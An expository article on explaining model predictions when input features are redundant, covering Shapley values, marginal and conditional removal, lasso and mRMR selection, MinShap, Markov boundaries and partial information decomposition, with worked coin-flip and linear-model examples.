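# Explaining Model Predictions by Groups of Redundant Input Features

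## Why single-feature scores mislead when inputs repeat each other

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each feature, or input variable, a number for how much it contributed to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. A feature might be the expression level of a gene, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a text. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, biologists use them to look for the genes behind a disease, and lenders use them to decide what to tell rejected applicants.

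Most attribution methods score features one at a time, which works well when each feature carries its own information. But in many datasets the features overlap. Genes in the same pathway rise and fall together, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour, and heavier people tend to have a higher body mass index. With inputs like these, single-feature scores can split the credit for one piece of information among many features, give it all to one, or give no credit to any of them. Group attribution scores sets of features instead.

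### How a feature gets its score

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A linear model multiplies each feature xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. For such a model, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) treats βᵢ as a natural global score and βᵢxᵢ as a natural local one. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no single coefficient per feature, so explaining them takes another approach.

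The usual approach is to hide some features and watch what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods work this way and differ in only three choices: how they hide features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they boil the measurements down to a score. Write D for the set of all d features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are visible. The simplest score is leave-one-out, the drop in output from hiding feature i alone:

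v(D) − v(D∖{i})

The Shapley value uses more of the measurements. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine revealing the features one after another in a random order and noting how much the output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

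The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The feature scores add up to v(D) − v(∅), the gap between the actual prediction and the output with every feature hidden. Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score, and a feature that never adds anything gets zero.

Most models need a value for every input, so hiding a feature means replacing its value. Marginal removal draws replacements from the data without regard to the visible features, while conditional removal draws only values that are plausible given the visible ones. In symbols, the marginal version of v(S) is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn independently of x_S, and the conditional version is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If a person's weight is visible and their body mass index is hidden, marginal removal may pair a very heavy person with a very low index, but conditional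 removal will not. The two methods give the same answer when the features are independent.

### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose a dataset has three features. x1 and x2 are always equal, perhaps because a spreadsheet lists one measurement twice. x3 is independent of them, and all three have mean 0. One team fits the model f = 2x1 + x3 and another fits g = x1 + x2 + x3. Because x1 always equals x2, the models give the same output on all real data. At the input (1, 1, 1), both output 3. Their average output is 0, so the feature scores have to account for a difference of 3.

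Under marginal removal, hiding x1 replaces it with values from other rows while x2 stays at 1. Those values average 0, so hiding x1 lowers the output of f by 2 and that of g by 1, whatever else is visible. Each Shapley value is therefore the coefficient times the input. Under conditional removal, if x2 = 1 is visible, x1 must also be 1. Whichever input appears first adds 2, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1 in both models. Conditional leave-one-out gives both inputs zero, because hiding one changes nothing while the other is visible.

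| Score at (1, 1, 1) | f = 2x1 + x3 | g = x1 + x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Conditional leave-one-out for x1, x2, x3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley values of the pair {x1, x2} and of x3, either removal rule | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

The marginal scores describe the two formulas correctly: f ignores x2, which matters if, say, the column x2 is about to be removed from the database. But the two sets of scores differ only because marginal removal averages over inputs that never occur, such as (−1, 1, 1), where the copies disagree and f gives −1 while g gives 1. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to marginal removal because a model has learned little about combinations absent from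 its training data, yet its behaviour there affects the explanation. They point to work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation makes the models look fair.

Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but they give x2 a score of 1 in a model that does not use it. Chen and colleagues report a real case in which conditional Shapley values gave body mass index high importance in a mortality risk model that does not take it as an input. This happened because the index correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. An auditor may want this behavior when checking whether a lender's model relies on a protected trait through other columns. Conditional scores are also harder to compute. Very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the analyst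 cannot simply average over matching rows and has to model how the features depend on each other.

Researchers have argued for both rules. Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal as the only rule that agrees with the ordinary axioms of probability. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) ties the choice to the purpose, using marginal removal to be "true to the model" and conditional removal to be "true to the data". That seems right, but choosing a rule does not by itself solve the problem of repeated inputs. For f, the shared measurement accounts for 2 of the 3 units of output, but no single feature has a conditional score of 2.

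Scoring the pair as one unit recovers the 2. There are now two players, the pair and x3. Revealing the pair adds 2 and revealing x3 adds 1, in either order and in both models. The two removal rules agree because x3 is independent of the pair. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this agreement for independent groups in general. The group score does not show how each model divides its weight between x1 and x2.

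### Partial overlap, retraining and extra copies

Leave-one-out can mislead even when features overlap only partially rather than being exact copies. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the output Y, with fresh random noise at each step. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add nothing about Y, so their leave-one-out scores are zero. Their Shapley values are positive because each adds information in some orders where it comes before x3. If x1 and every noise term have variance 1, and the value of a set is the variance of Y that it explains, the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 1, although x3 alone explains 3 units of variance. A leave-one-out score of zero therefore shows only that the other features can replace this one, which may still be informative, and a positive Shapley value does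 not mean that removing the feature would make the prediction worse.

Repeated inputs also make rankings unstable. Training on the same data can produce f in one run and its mirror image, 2x2 + x3, in another, which swaps the marginal scores of x1 and x2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if two features swap places between two models, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking follows the scores of each model, a stable one is the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and a complete one orders every pair of features. A stable and complete ranking must put x1 above x2 for both models or below it for both, so it contradicts the scores of one of them.

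In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. A ranking that fits only one model is enough for a bank that must explain a decision by the model it runs, but it can mislead a biologist who reads it as a fact about a disease.

The size of the imbalance depends on the training method. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, so the feature that happens to be chosen first captures most of the signal it shares with its near-copies. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the score of that feature and the score of a near-copy, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3. In their experiments, which counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula overstates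 the effect for ordinary settings. Random forests train their trees independently, and the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

One proposed remedy is to average the scores of 25 or more retrained models. Averaging the marginal scores of f and its mirror image gives (1, 1, 1), a tie between x1 and x2. This removes the arbitrary choice between the two features but still splits the credit for one measurement between them.

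Each copy's score shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose ten identical features replace the pair and the model's total weight on them stays at 2. Under conditional removal, only the first copy to appear adds anything, and each copy comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 2/10 = 0.2. Feature x3 still scores 1, so it ranks first with five times the score of any copy, although the repeated measurement accounts for twice as much of the output. An analyst who discards every feature scoring below 0.5 would drop all ten copies and lose the more important of the two signals. Marginal scores can also mislead. If the model spreads its weight evenly, each copy again scores 0.2, and if it puts all its weight on one copy, that copy scores 2 and the other nine score 0. Scored as one unit, the ten copies get 2 in every case.

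People who work with large real datasets describe the same pattern. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, write that the joint contribution of strongly dependent features is split into many small Shapley values, and that such dependence is typical in most applied fields. Miroshnikov and colleagues add that informative features fall to the bottom of the ranking while less useful but independent ones rise. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) gives synonyms in text and sensors with correlated readings as typical cases, and scores sets of such features directly.

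In the ten-copy example, the score of x3 stayed the same because x3 enters the model through simple addition. In other models, copying one feature can also change the scores of the others. Kumar and colleagues derived general formulas for how conditional Shapley values change when a dataset gains an exact copy of a feature. Consider the model h = 2 × x1 × x3 at an input where both features equal 1. Neither feature moves the expected output without the other, so each scores 1. If we add x2, a copy of x1, their formulas give x3 a score of 4/3 and x1 and x2 scores of 1/3 each, for a total of 2/3, even though the model and its predictions are the same as before. Kumar and colleagues note that if a sensitive trait has an exact stand-in among the other columns, two fairness audits of the same model can therefore produce different scores depending on whether they count the stand-in as a feature.

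### Why sparse selectors drop copies

Some methods choose a short list of features and discard the rest. The best known is the lasso, a form of linear regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.

When two features x1 and x2 are exact copies, the lasso can divide the weight between them in many equally good ways. If the best total weight is 2, the coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) fit equally well and carry the same penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that every such division with matching signs is an equally good solution, so which one the user gets depends on the software's inner workings. Exact ties are a special case. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, reviews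 results showing that the solution is unique with probability one when the features come from a continuous distribution, which covers near-copies that differ by a little measurement noise.

When two features are near-copies, the lasso's unique solution often keeps one and drops the other. Shifting weight between them doesn't change the penalty as long as both coefficients keep the same sign, so only the small differences between the two columns matter. Using those differences to improve the fit takes a large shift in weight, which typically continues until one coefficient reaches zero, where the penalty starts to rise. Which feature is kept can depend on noise in the sample. Zou and Hastie describe keeping one feature as a tendency, while Caraker and colleagues state as a rule that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. That rule cannot be right for exact copies,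 where coefficients of (1, 1) are as good as (2, 0).

Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the coefficients. For two identical features, the squares sum to 4 with coefficients (2, 0) but to 2 with (1, 1), so exact copies get equal coefficients. Strongly correlated features also tend to enter or leave the model together.

Whether dropping redundant features does harm depends on what the list is for. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) separates two tasks. Someone designing a diagnostic test wants the smallest set of genes that classifies patients well, and a second gene carrying the same information would only add to the cost. Someone trying to understand how a cancer develops wants every gene involved, and a list that keeps one gene from each pathway leaves out most of the mechanism. Small samples make the problem worse. Zou and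 Hastie describe gene-expression datasets with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples, where the lasso cannot select more genes than there are samples. They think an ideal method would include a whole group of related genes once it had selected one of them. In *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (2020), Masoomi, Wu and colleagues similarly object that mRMR, a method that selects relevant features with as little overlap as possible, picks only one of two genes that are both predictive and strongly dependent on each other. They want both genes selected and labelled as belonging together.

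### Features that repeat each other and features that work together

Some features form a group because they are informative in combination, not because they repeat each other. In the model h = 2 × x1 × x3, the features x1 and x3 are independent. Neither alone shifts the expected output from 0, but together they produce an output of 2.

Shapley values can be the same for redundant features as for features that act jointly. At an input of ones, the copies x1 and x2 in g each get a conditional score of 1, and so do the partners x1 and x3 in h. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces this to the Shapley formula, which divides the value of any interaction evenly among the features involved, whether the interaction comes from shared information or from joint action. Simpler scores, based on hiding or revealing one feature, do differ between the two cases. Hiding one copy leaves the prediction unchanged, while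 hiding one partner removes the full 2. Revealing one copy alone adds the full 2, while revealing one partner alone adds nothing.

Older work on feature selection also grouped redundancy and synergy together. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) calls a feature strongly relevant if it adds information about the output no matter which other features are already known. The paper points out that the weaker label, for features that add information given some sets of known features but not others, covers both correlated features and features that act in synergy.

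A single dataset can contain both kinds of group. Let the output equal a feature a, let b be an independent coin flip, and let c be 1 exactly when a and b differ. Neither b nor c alone carries any information about the output, but together they determine it, so the pair repeats a. A method that compares features only two at a time would not group any of these features.

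## Defining redundancy with mutual information

Information theory has measures of dependence that apply to any kind of dependence and to whole sets of features. A definition of redundancy based on correlations between pairs of features would miss cases like the last example, where b and c repeat a only when together.

### Entropy and mutual information in coin flips

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

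H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all values x

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent fair coins have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after someone sees X. Mutual information is the difference that seeing X makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

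Let A be a fair coin flip. An exact copy of A has 1 bit of mutual information with A, and an independent coin flip B has 0 bits. A noisy copy that matches A 90% of the time has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the information that X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z:

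I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, points out that partial correlation, a common alternative for continuous variables, lacks this property.

Knowing Z can lower the information in X or raise it. If X, Y and Z are all copies of A, then X alone gives 1 bit about Y, but it gives 0 bits to someone who knows Z. Now let Y be 1 exactly when A and B differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A alone gives 0 bits about Y, but it gives 1 bit to someone who knows B, an example of synergy. The chain rule covers both cases:

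I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

For the copies, the total is 1 + 0 = 1 bit. For XOR it is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

### Redundant for the inputs, redundant for the output

Masoomi and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of redundancy. Write X for all the features together, Xⱼ for one of them and Z for any set of variables. The feature Xⱼ is representation redundant with respect to Z if

I(Xⱼ;X) ≠ 0 and I(Xⱼ;X|Z) = 0

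and it is relevant redundant with respect to Z if

I(Xⱼ;Y) ≠ 0 and I(Xⱼ;Y|Z) = 0

Representation redundancy concerns only the inputs, while relevant redundancy concerns the information they carry about the output. The condition I(Xⱼ;X) ≠ 0 has no practical effect because X contains Xⱼ, so the condition holds for any feature that varies. Masoomi and colleagues include it to give the two definitions the same form.

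When the features are discrete, I(Xⱼ;X|Z) equals H(Xⱼ|Z), because X contains Xⱼ. Representation redundancy therefore requires Z to determine Xⱼ completely. A copy that matches the original 99% of the time does not qualify, because it still carries 0.08 bits of information that the original doesn't. The Group Interpreter, which Masoomi and colleagues build on these definitions, is designed to keep this leftover information small.

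If Z determines Xⱼ, then Xⱼ adds no information about Y or any other variable beyond what Z provides. So a representation redundant feature is also relevant redundant unless I(Xⱼ;Y) = 0. The table applies both definitions to X1, with Z = {X2}. A and B are independent fair coins.

| Case | Bits of X1 not determined by X2 | Bits X1 alone gives about Y | Bits X1 adds about Y given X2 | Representation redundant? | Relevant redundant? |
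|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = X2 = A, Y = A | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| X1 = X2 = B, Y = A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| X1 = (A, B), X2 = A, Y = A | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| X1 = X2 = A, X3 = B, Y = A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| X1 = A, X2 = B, Y = A XOR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |

When X1 = (A, B), X1 is a single feature with four possible values that records both coins. A gene whose activity reflects both a disease and the patient's age would be similar. If another feature already reveals the disease, the gene adds nothing to the diagnosis but still carries information about age. Redundancy also depends on direction. Here X2 is redundant given X1 in both senses, because X1 determines X2.

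The two cases where X1 and X2 are copies but not relevant redundant have identical numbers, but the coin B is useless when Y = A, while the coin A is essential when Y = A XOR B. In the second case, I(A;Y) = 0, so A cannot be relevant redundant with respect to any Z. The definition therefore does not count a second copy of A as relevant redundant, even though deleting that copy would lose no information about Y.

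Elsewhere in the same paper, Masoomi and colleagues count a feature as relevant if I(Xⱼ;Y) ≠ 0 or if I(Xⱼ;Y|S) ≠ 0 for some set S of features. Replacing I(Xⱼ;Y) ≠ 0 with this broader test would repair the definition, because it would include the copies of A but exclude the copies of the useless coin.

A relevant redundant feature may also be unsafe to delete if Z omits any of the features that will remain. Let X1 = (A, B), X2 = A and X3 = C, where C is a third fair coin, and let Y consist of two bits, A and B XOR C. X1 alone gives 1 bit about Y and adds nothing given X2, so it is relevant redundant with respect to X2. But X1 adds 1 bit given both X2 and X3, so deleting it would lose that bit.

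### Removing redundant features or keeping them together

Much of the older work on feature selection aimed to get rid of redundancy. Koller and Sahami (1996) argued that the goal should be to eliminate any feature that gives little or no information beyond what the remaining features provide. The usual way to describe the result is a Markov blanket, a set M of features that makes all the others uninformative about Y:

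I(Y; all features outside M | M) = 0

By the chain rule, M then carries all the information that the full set has about Y, so it is a sufficient set. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that stops being one when any of its members are removed. Some authors, including Mielniczuk, use "Markov blanket" for the boundary itself. In the chain from the previous section, x1 → x2 → x3 → Y, the boundary is {x3}.

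Checking all 2ᵈ subsets of d features is impractical, so many methods add one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest I(Xⱼ;Y|S), where S is the set chosen so far. But this quantity is hard to estimate from data. Mielniczuk gives the example of ten chosen features with two values each, which have 1,024 combinations. A sample of 1,000 rows averages about one row per combination, compared with about 500 rows per value when conditioning on a single feature.

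Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection (mRMR), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids the problem by using only pairs of variables. At each step it adds the feature with the highest score, which *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019) writes as

score(Xⱼ) = I(Xⱼ;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xⱼ;Xₛ), summed over the features Xₛ in S

The first term is the feature's relevance, and the second penalizes its average overlap with the features already chosen. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) explains that without this penalty, the method tends to pick features that are highly correlated with each other.

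Suppose Y consists of three independent fair coins A, B and C. Features X1 and X2 both equal A, X3 matches B 90% of the time, and X4 matches C 80% of the time. Their relevance is 1, 1, 0.53 and 0.28 bits.

1. X1 and X2 tie for first place. Say mRMR picks X1.
2. X2 now scores 1 − 1 = 0, while X3 keeps its 0.53 and X4 its 0.28. mRMR picks X3.
3. X2 now scores 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, because the penalty averages its full overlap with X1 and its zero overlap with X3. mRMR picks X2 over X4, although X2 adds nothing and X4 would add 0.28 bits.

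mRMR can therefore select a copy of a feature it has already chosen, once the chosen set has grown. This means that Masoomi and colleagues' remark that mRMR picks only one of two dependent features is not always true.

Mielniczuk's formula for the information a feature really adds shows what else the score leaves out:

I(Xⱼ;Y|S) = I(Xⱼ;Y) − I(Xⱼ;S) + I(Xⱼ;S|Y)

mRMR omits the last term. If Y = A XOR B and A is already in S, then B scores 0, although it adds 1 bit, all of it from the omitted term. The penalty can also count overlap that has nothing to do with the output. Let X1 = (A, C), X2 = (B, C) and Y = (A, B). After mRMR picks X1, X2 scores 1 − 1 = 0 because both features record C, yet X2 is the only source of B.

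Masoomi and colleagues, by contrast, want to keep redundant features together as a group. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, instead list all the smallest sets of features that are equally predictive. They argue that if several sets of risk factors predict a disease equally well, it is misleading to report one set and call the other factors superfluous. A full list also lets a clinic choose the set that is cheapest to measure. A group is more compact when features can replace each other one by one. With ten pairs of identical features, for example, a full list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, while ten groups of two describe the same choices.

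### MinShap: taking the minimum instead of the average

As the chain showed, a feature can have a positive Shapley value without being needed. To find the features that are needed, *MinShap* replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum. Write the gain from adding feature j to a set S as

Δⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)

Here v(S) measures how well the best possible predictor can do using only the features in S. If the measure is the logarithmic loss in bits, the gain is exactly I(Xⱼ;Y|S). The MinShap score is the smallest gain over all sets S that do not contain j:

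φⱼᵐⁱⁿ = min Δⱼ(S)

The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger one. Formally, if Δⱼ(S) = 0 and T is a larger set that contains S but not j, then Δⱼ(T) = 0. The paper proves that under this condition, φⱼᵐⁱⁿ = 0 exactly when Δⱼ(D∖{j}) = 0, meaning that the feature adds nothing once all the others are available.

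If the gain is zero for some set S, then by null monotonicity it is also zero for the largest possible set, D∖{j}. Conversely, if the gain is zero for D∖{j}, then the minimum is zero, because D∖{j} is one of the sets the minimum is taken over and gains are never negative.

For the chain, each entry below is the extra variance of Y that a feature explains when it appears in the given order.

| Order of appearance | x1 | x2 | x3 |
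|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only x3 has a positive minimum, so MinShap selects the Markov boundary {x3}.

Null monotonicity fails for XOR. A adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 bit to {B}, and the same holds with the coins swapped. Both features therefore have a minimum of 0, so MinShap would discard them even though together they determine Y. The paper excludes such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph of causes and effects implies it. It also assumes that Y does not cause any of the features.

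*MinShap* includes a proof that these two assumptions guarantee null monotonicity, but the proof misses a case. Let A and B now be independent quantities, let C = A + B + noise and let Y = B + noise, where A, B and each noise term have variance 1. A alone explains nothing about Y. Given C, however, A helps determine how much of C came from B, and the explained variance of Y rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The theorem's conclusion still holds if the graph includes all the common causes, because a direct cause of Y then adds information to every set, and any other feature adds nothing once all the direct causes are available.

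Because the theorem makes MinShap and leave-one-out agree on which features score zero, the case for MinShap depends on how it behaves with limited data. In practice, the method samples random feature orders, fits a model at each step and tests whether the smallest gain is clearly above zero. The experiments used 50 orders on four simulated problems, each with 20 features and 3,000 samples, and repeated each problem 100 times. Stability, measured as the share of selected features that two runs had in common, averaged 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out. Repeating leave-one-out on random halves of the data raised its stability to between 0.72 and 1.00, but took much longer.

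Because MinShap is strict, it missed many real signals in small samples, where leave-one-out selected features more accurately. On data from 20,640 California housing districts, MinShap with random forests kept only latitude, longitude and median income, while leave-one-out kept seven of the eight features. The model with seven features had a mean squared error of 0.320, compared with 0.346 for the model with three, so at least some of the features that MinShap dropped were useful for prediction.

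### Exact copies score zero

Let x1 and x2 both equal a fair coin flip A, and let Y = A. Each copy has a Shapley value of 1/2, but it adds nothing when the other copy comes first, so its MinShap score is 0. A test that discards every feature with a score of 0 removes both copies and loses all the information about Y.

The theorem still holds here, since each copy adds nothing given the other. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about a set from results about single features. *MinShap* aims to find the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together. To avoid searching all subsets, it looks for the features that add something given all the others. The paper notes that these two sets are the same only under "standard uniqueness assumptions", which require Y to have a single Markov boundary. With two copies, {x1} and {x2} are both Markov boundaries.

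For this assumption, *MinShap* cites *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013), which states that the boundary is always unique for distributions with the intersection property, including all faithful distributions. For two features, the property means that if Y is independent of x1 given x2, and independent of x2 given x1, then Y is independent of the pair. Copies violate this property because they meet both conditions, but Y depends on the pair.

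The same failure occurs whenever one set of features can replace another. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) gives an example with six features. The first two can replace each other, the third can replace the fourth and fifth together and vice versa, and the sixth has no substitute. Y then has four Markov boundaries, two with three features and two with four. Only the sixth feature belongs to all four, so a test of single features would keep it and drop the other five.

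Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, argue that such cases are rare in practice. They prove that the boundary is unique if every combination of feature values is possible, which measurement noise usually ensures. But exact redundancy can also come from how analysts prepare data. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe the common practice of encoding a colour with four possible values as four yes-or-no features. Any three of these determine the fourth, so a test that checks whether each feature adds information given the others would discard all four, and the colour with them.

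When two features measure the same quantity with little noise, each adds little once the other is known. Suppose A has variance 1, Y is A plus noise of variance 1, and x1 and x2 measure A with independent errors of variance 0.01. One measurement explains 0.990 units of the variance of Y, and both together explain 0.995. Each feature's gain given the other is about 0.005, so a test would need a very large sample to distinguish it from zero.

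Kohavi and John also give an example that combines copies with XOR. Five features take the values 0 and 1, with X4 always the opposite of X2 and X5 the opposite of X3, and Y = X1 XOR X2. Predicting Y requires X1 and either X2 or X4, while X3 and X5 are useless. No feature alone is informative about Y, so none is relevant redundant, and every MinShap score is 0. Leave-one-out keeps X1 but drops both X2 and X4, and X1 alone is not informative about Y.

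Analysts can avoid losing both copies by deleting one feature at a time and testing again after each deletion. After x1 is deleted, x2 adds 1 bit, so it is kept. This gives a Markov boundary, but which copy is kept depends on the order of the tests. *MCIR* (2026), a feature score based on conditional mutual information, has a similar limitation. It measures what each feature adds beyond a chosen set of related features, so an exact copy of anything in that set scores zero. If the set for x1 contains x2 but the set for x2 does not contain x1, x2 gets the credit. The paper acknowledges that the score cannot distinguish an original from its copy.

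A feature can therefore score zero in two situations. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos call a feature redundant if it is informative in some context but belongs to none of the smallest sufficient sets, like x1 and x2 in the chain. They call it replaceable if it belongs to some of these sets but not all, like the two copies of A. An analyst can delete all the redundant features together but must keep at least one of the copies. Testing the copies as a pair reveals the difference, because removing both lowers the information about Y from 1 bit to 0.

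## Separating shared information from information found only in combination

Two features can repeat each other and also reveal something that neither reveals alone. Mutual information then gives the total but not the split. Let A, B and C be independent fair coins, and compare two datasets:

- In the first, X1 = A, X2 = B and Y = (A, B).
- In the second, X1 = (A, B), X2 = (A, C) and Y = (A, B XOR C).

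In both datasets, each feature alone gives 1 bit about Y and the two together give 2 bits, so each adds 1 bit to the other. In the first dataset, each feature supplies a different half of the output. In the second, both features supply A, and neither gives any information about B XOR C without the other. Without X1, an analyst can't recover A in the first dataset but can still read it from X2 in the second.

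### Total correlation and interaction information

Total correlation measures how far a set of variables is from being independent. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(X1, …, Xn) = H(X1) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1, …, Xn)

Two copies of a fair coin flip have a total correlation of 1 bit, because their separate entropies add up to 2 bits and their joint entropy is 1 bit. Independent variables have a total correlation of 0. Total correlation also captures dependence that pairwise comparisons miss. If A and B are independent fair coin flips, any two of A, B and A XOR B are independent, but the three together have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

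Total correlation computed on the features alone measures redundancy among the inputs and ignores the output. Including the output still doesn't separate redundancy from synergy, because total correlation is positive for both. It is 2 bits when X1, X2 and Y are all copies of one fair coin flip, which is redundancy, and 1 bit when X1 and X2 are independent fair flips and Y = X1 XOR X2, which is synergy.

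Interaction information compares what two features give together with what they give separately:

II(X1;X2;Y) = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) = I(X1;Y|X2) − I(X1;Y)

With this sign, positive interaction information means net synergy and negative interaction information means net redundancy. For example, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for copies of a coin and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for XOR. Some papers, including *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026), use the opposite sign and call the quantity co-information.

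Both datasets above have an interaction information of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The first has no redundancy or synergy, while in the second, one shared bit cancels one synergistic bit. The O-information, which extends the idea to larger sets of variables, has the same weakness. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes it as a net balance that does not separate redundancy from synergy.

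### Four parts, three equations

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010 to keep the two apart. For two inputs, it divides the information about the output into four parts: R, which either input provides; U1 and U2, which only X1 or only X2 provides; and S, which requires both. The redundancy here concerns the output, as in Masoomi and colleagues' relevant redundancy. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

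I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Subtracting the first two from the third gives II = S − R, which is why redundancy and synergy cancel in interaction information.

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Raising R and S by the same amount and lowering U1 and U2 by that amount leaves all three equations true. Someone therefore has to supply a fourth condition, usually a definition of R. If no part may be negative, R must lie between two limits:

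max(0, −II) ≤ R ≤ min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y))

Van Santen and colleagues show that the two limits coincide exactly when one input has no information about Y or adds none to what the other provides. All measures with non-negative parts therefore agree when one feature makes another superfluous, as with exact copies.

A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets R to its upper limit. It assumes that the stronger input reveals everything the weaker one does. The table applies MMI to three cases. The inputs to XOR and AND are independent fair coin flips, and all values are in bits.

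| Case | X1 alone | X2 alone | Both | Shared | Unique (each) | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: X1 = X2 = Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X1 XOR X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1 AND X2 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND of two fair coins, Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. Y is certain to be 0 when X1 = 0 and has 1 bit of uncertainty when X1 = 1, so the average uncertainty left after seeing X1 is 0.5 bits. X1 therefore gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about Y, and by symmetry so does X2. Under MMI, the shared information is the full 0.311 bits, which leaves 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

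### Can independent inputs share information?

The first two rows of the table are uncontroversial, because the limits on R coincide. For AND, R can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and some published measures give 0 while others give 0.311. If R is 0, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. Another measure, I_dep, gives 0.082 bits of shared information.

The case for R = 0 is that the coins are independent, so it is odd to claim that X1 and X2 hold the same information. MMI gives an even odder answer for the first dataset in this section, where Y = (A, B). Each coin gives 1 bit about Y, so MMI counts 1 bit as shared and 1 bit as synergistic, although one input reveals only A and the other only B. Harder and colleagues criticised Williams and Beer's original measure for the same result. They proposed the identity property, which requires the shared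 information to equal I(X1;X2) when the output is the pair of inputs. For independent coins, I(X1;X2) is 0.

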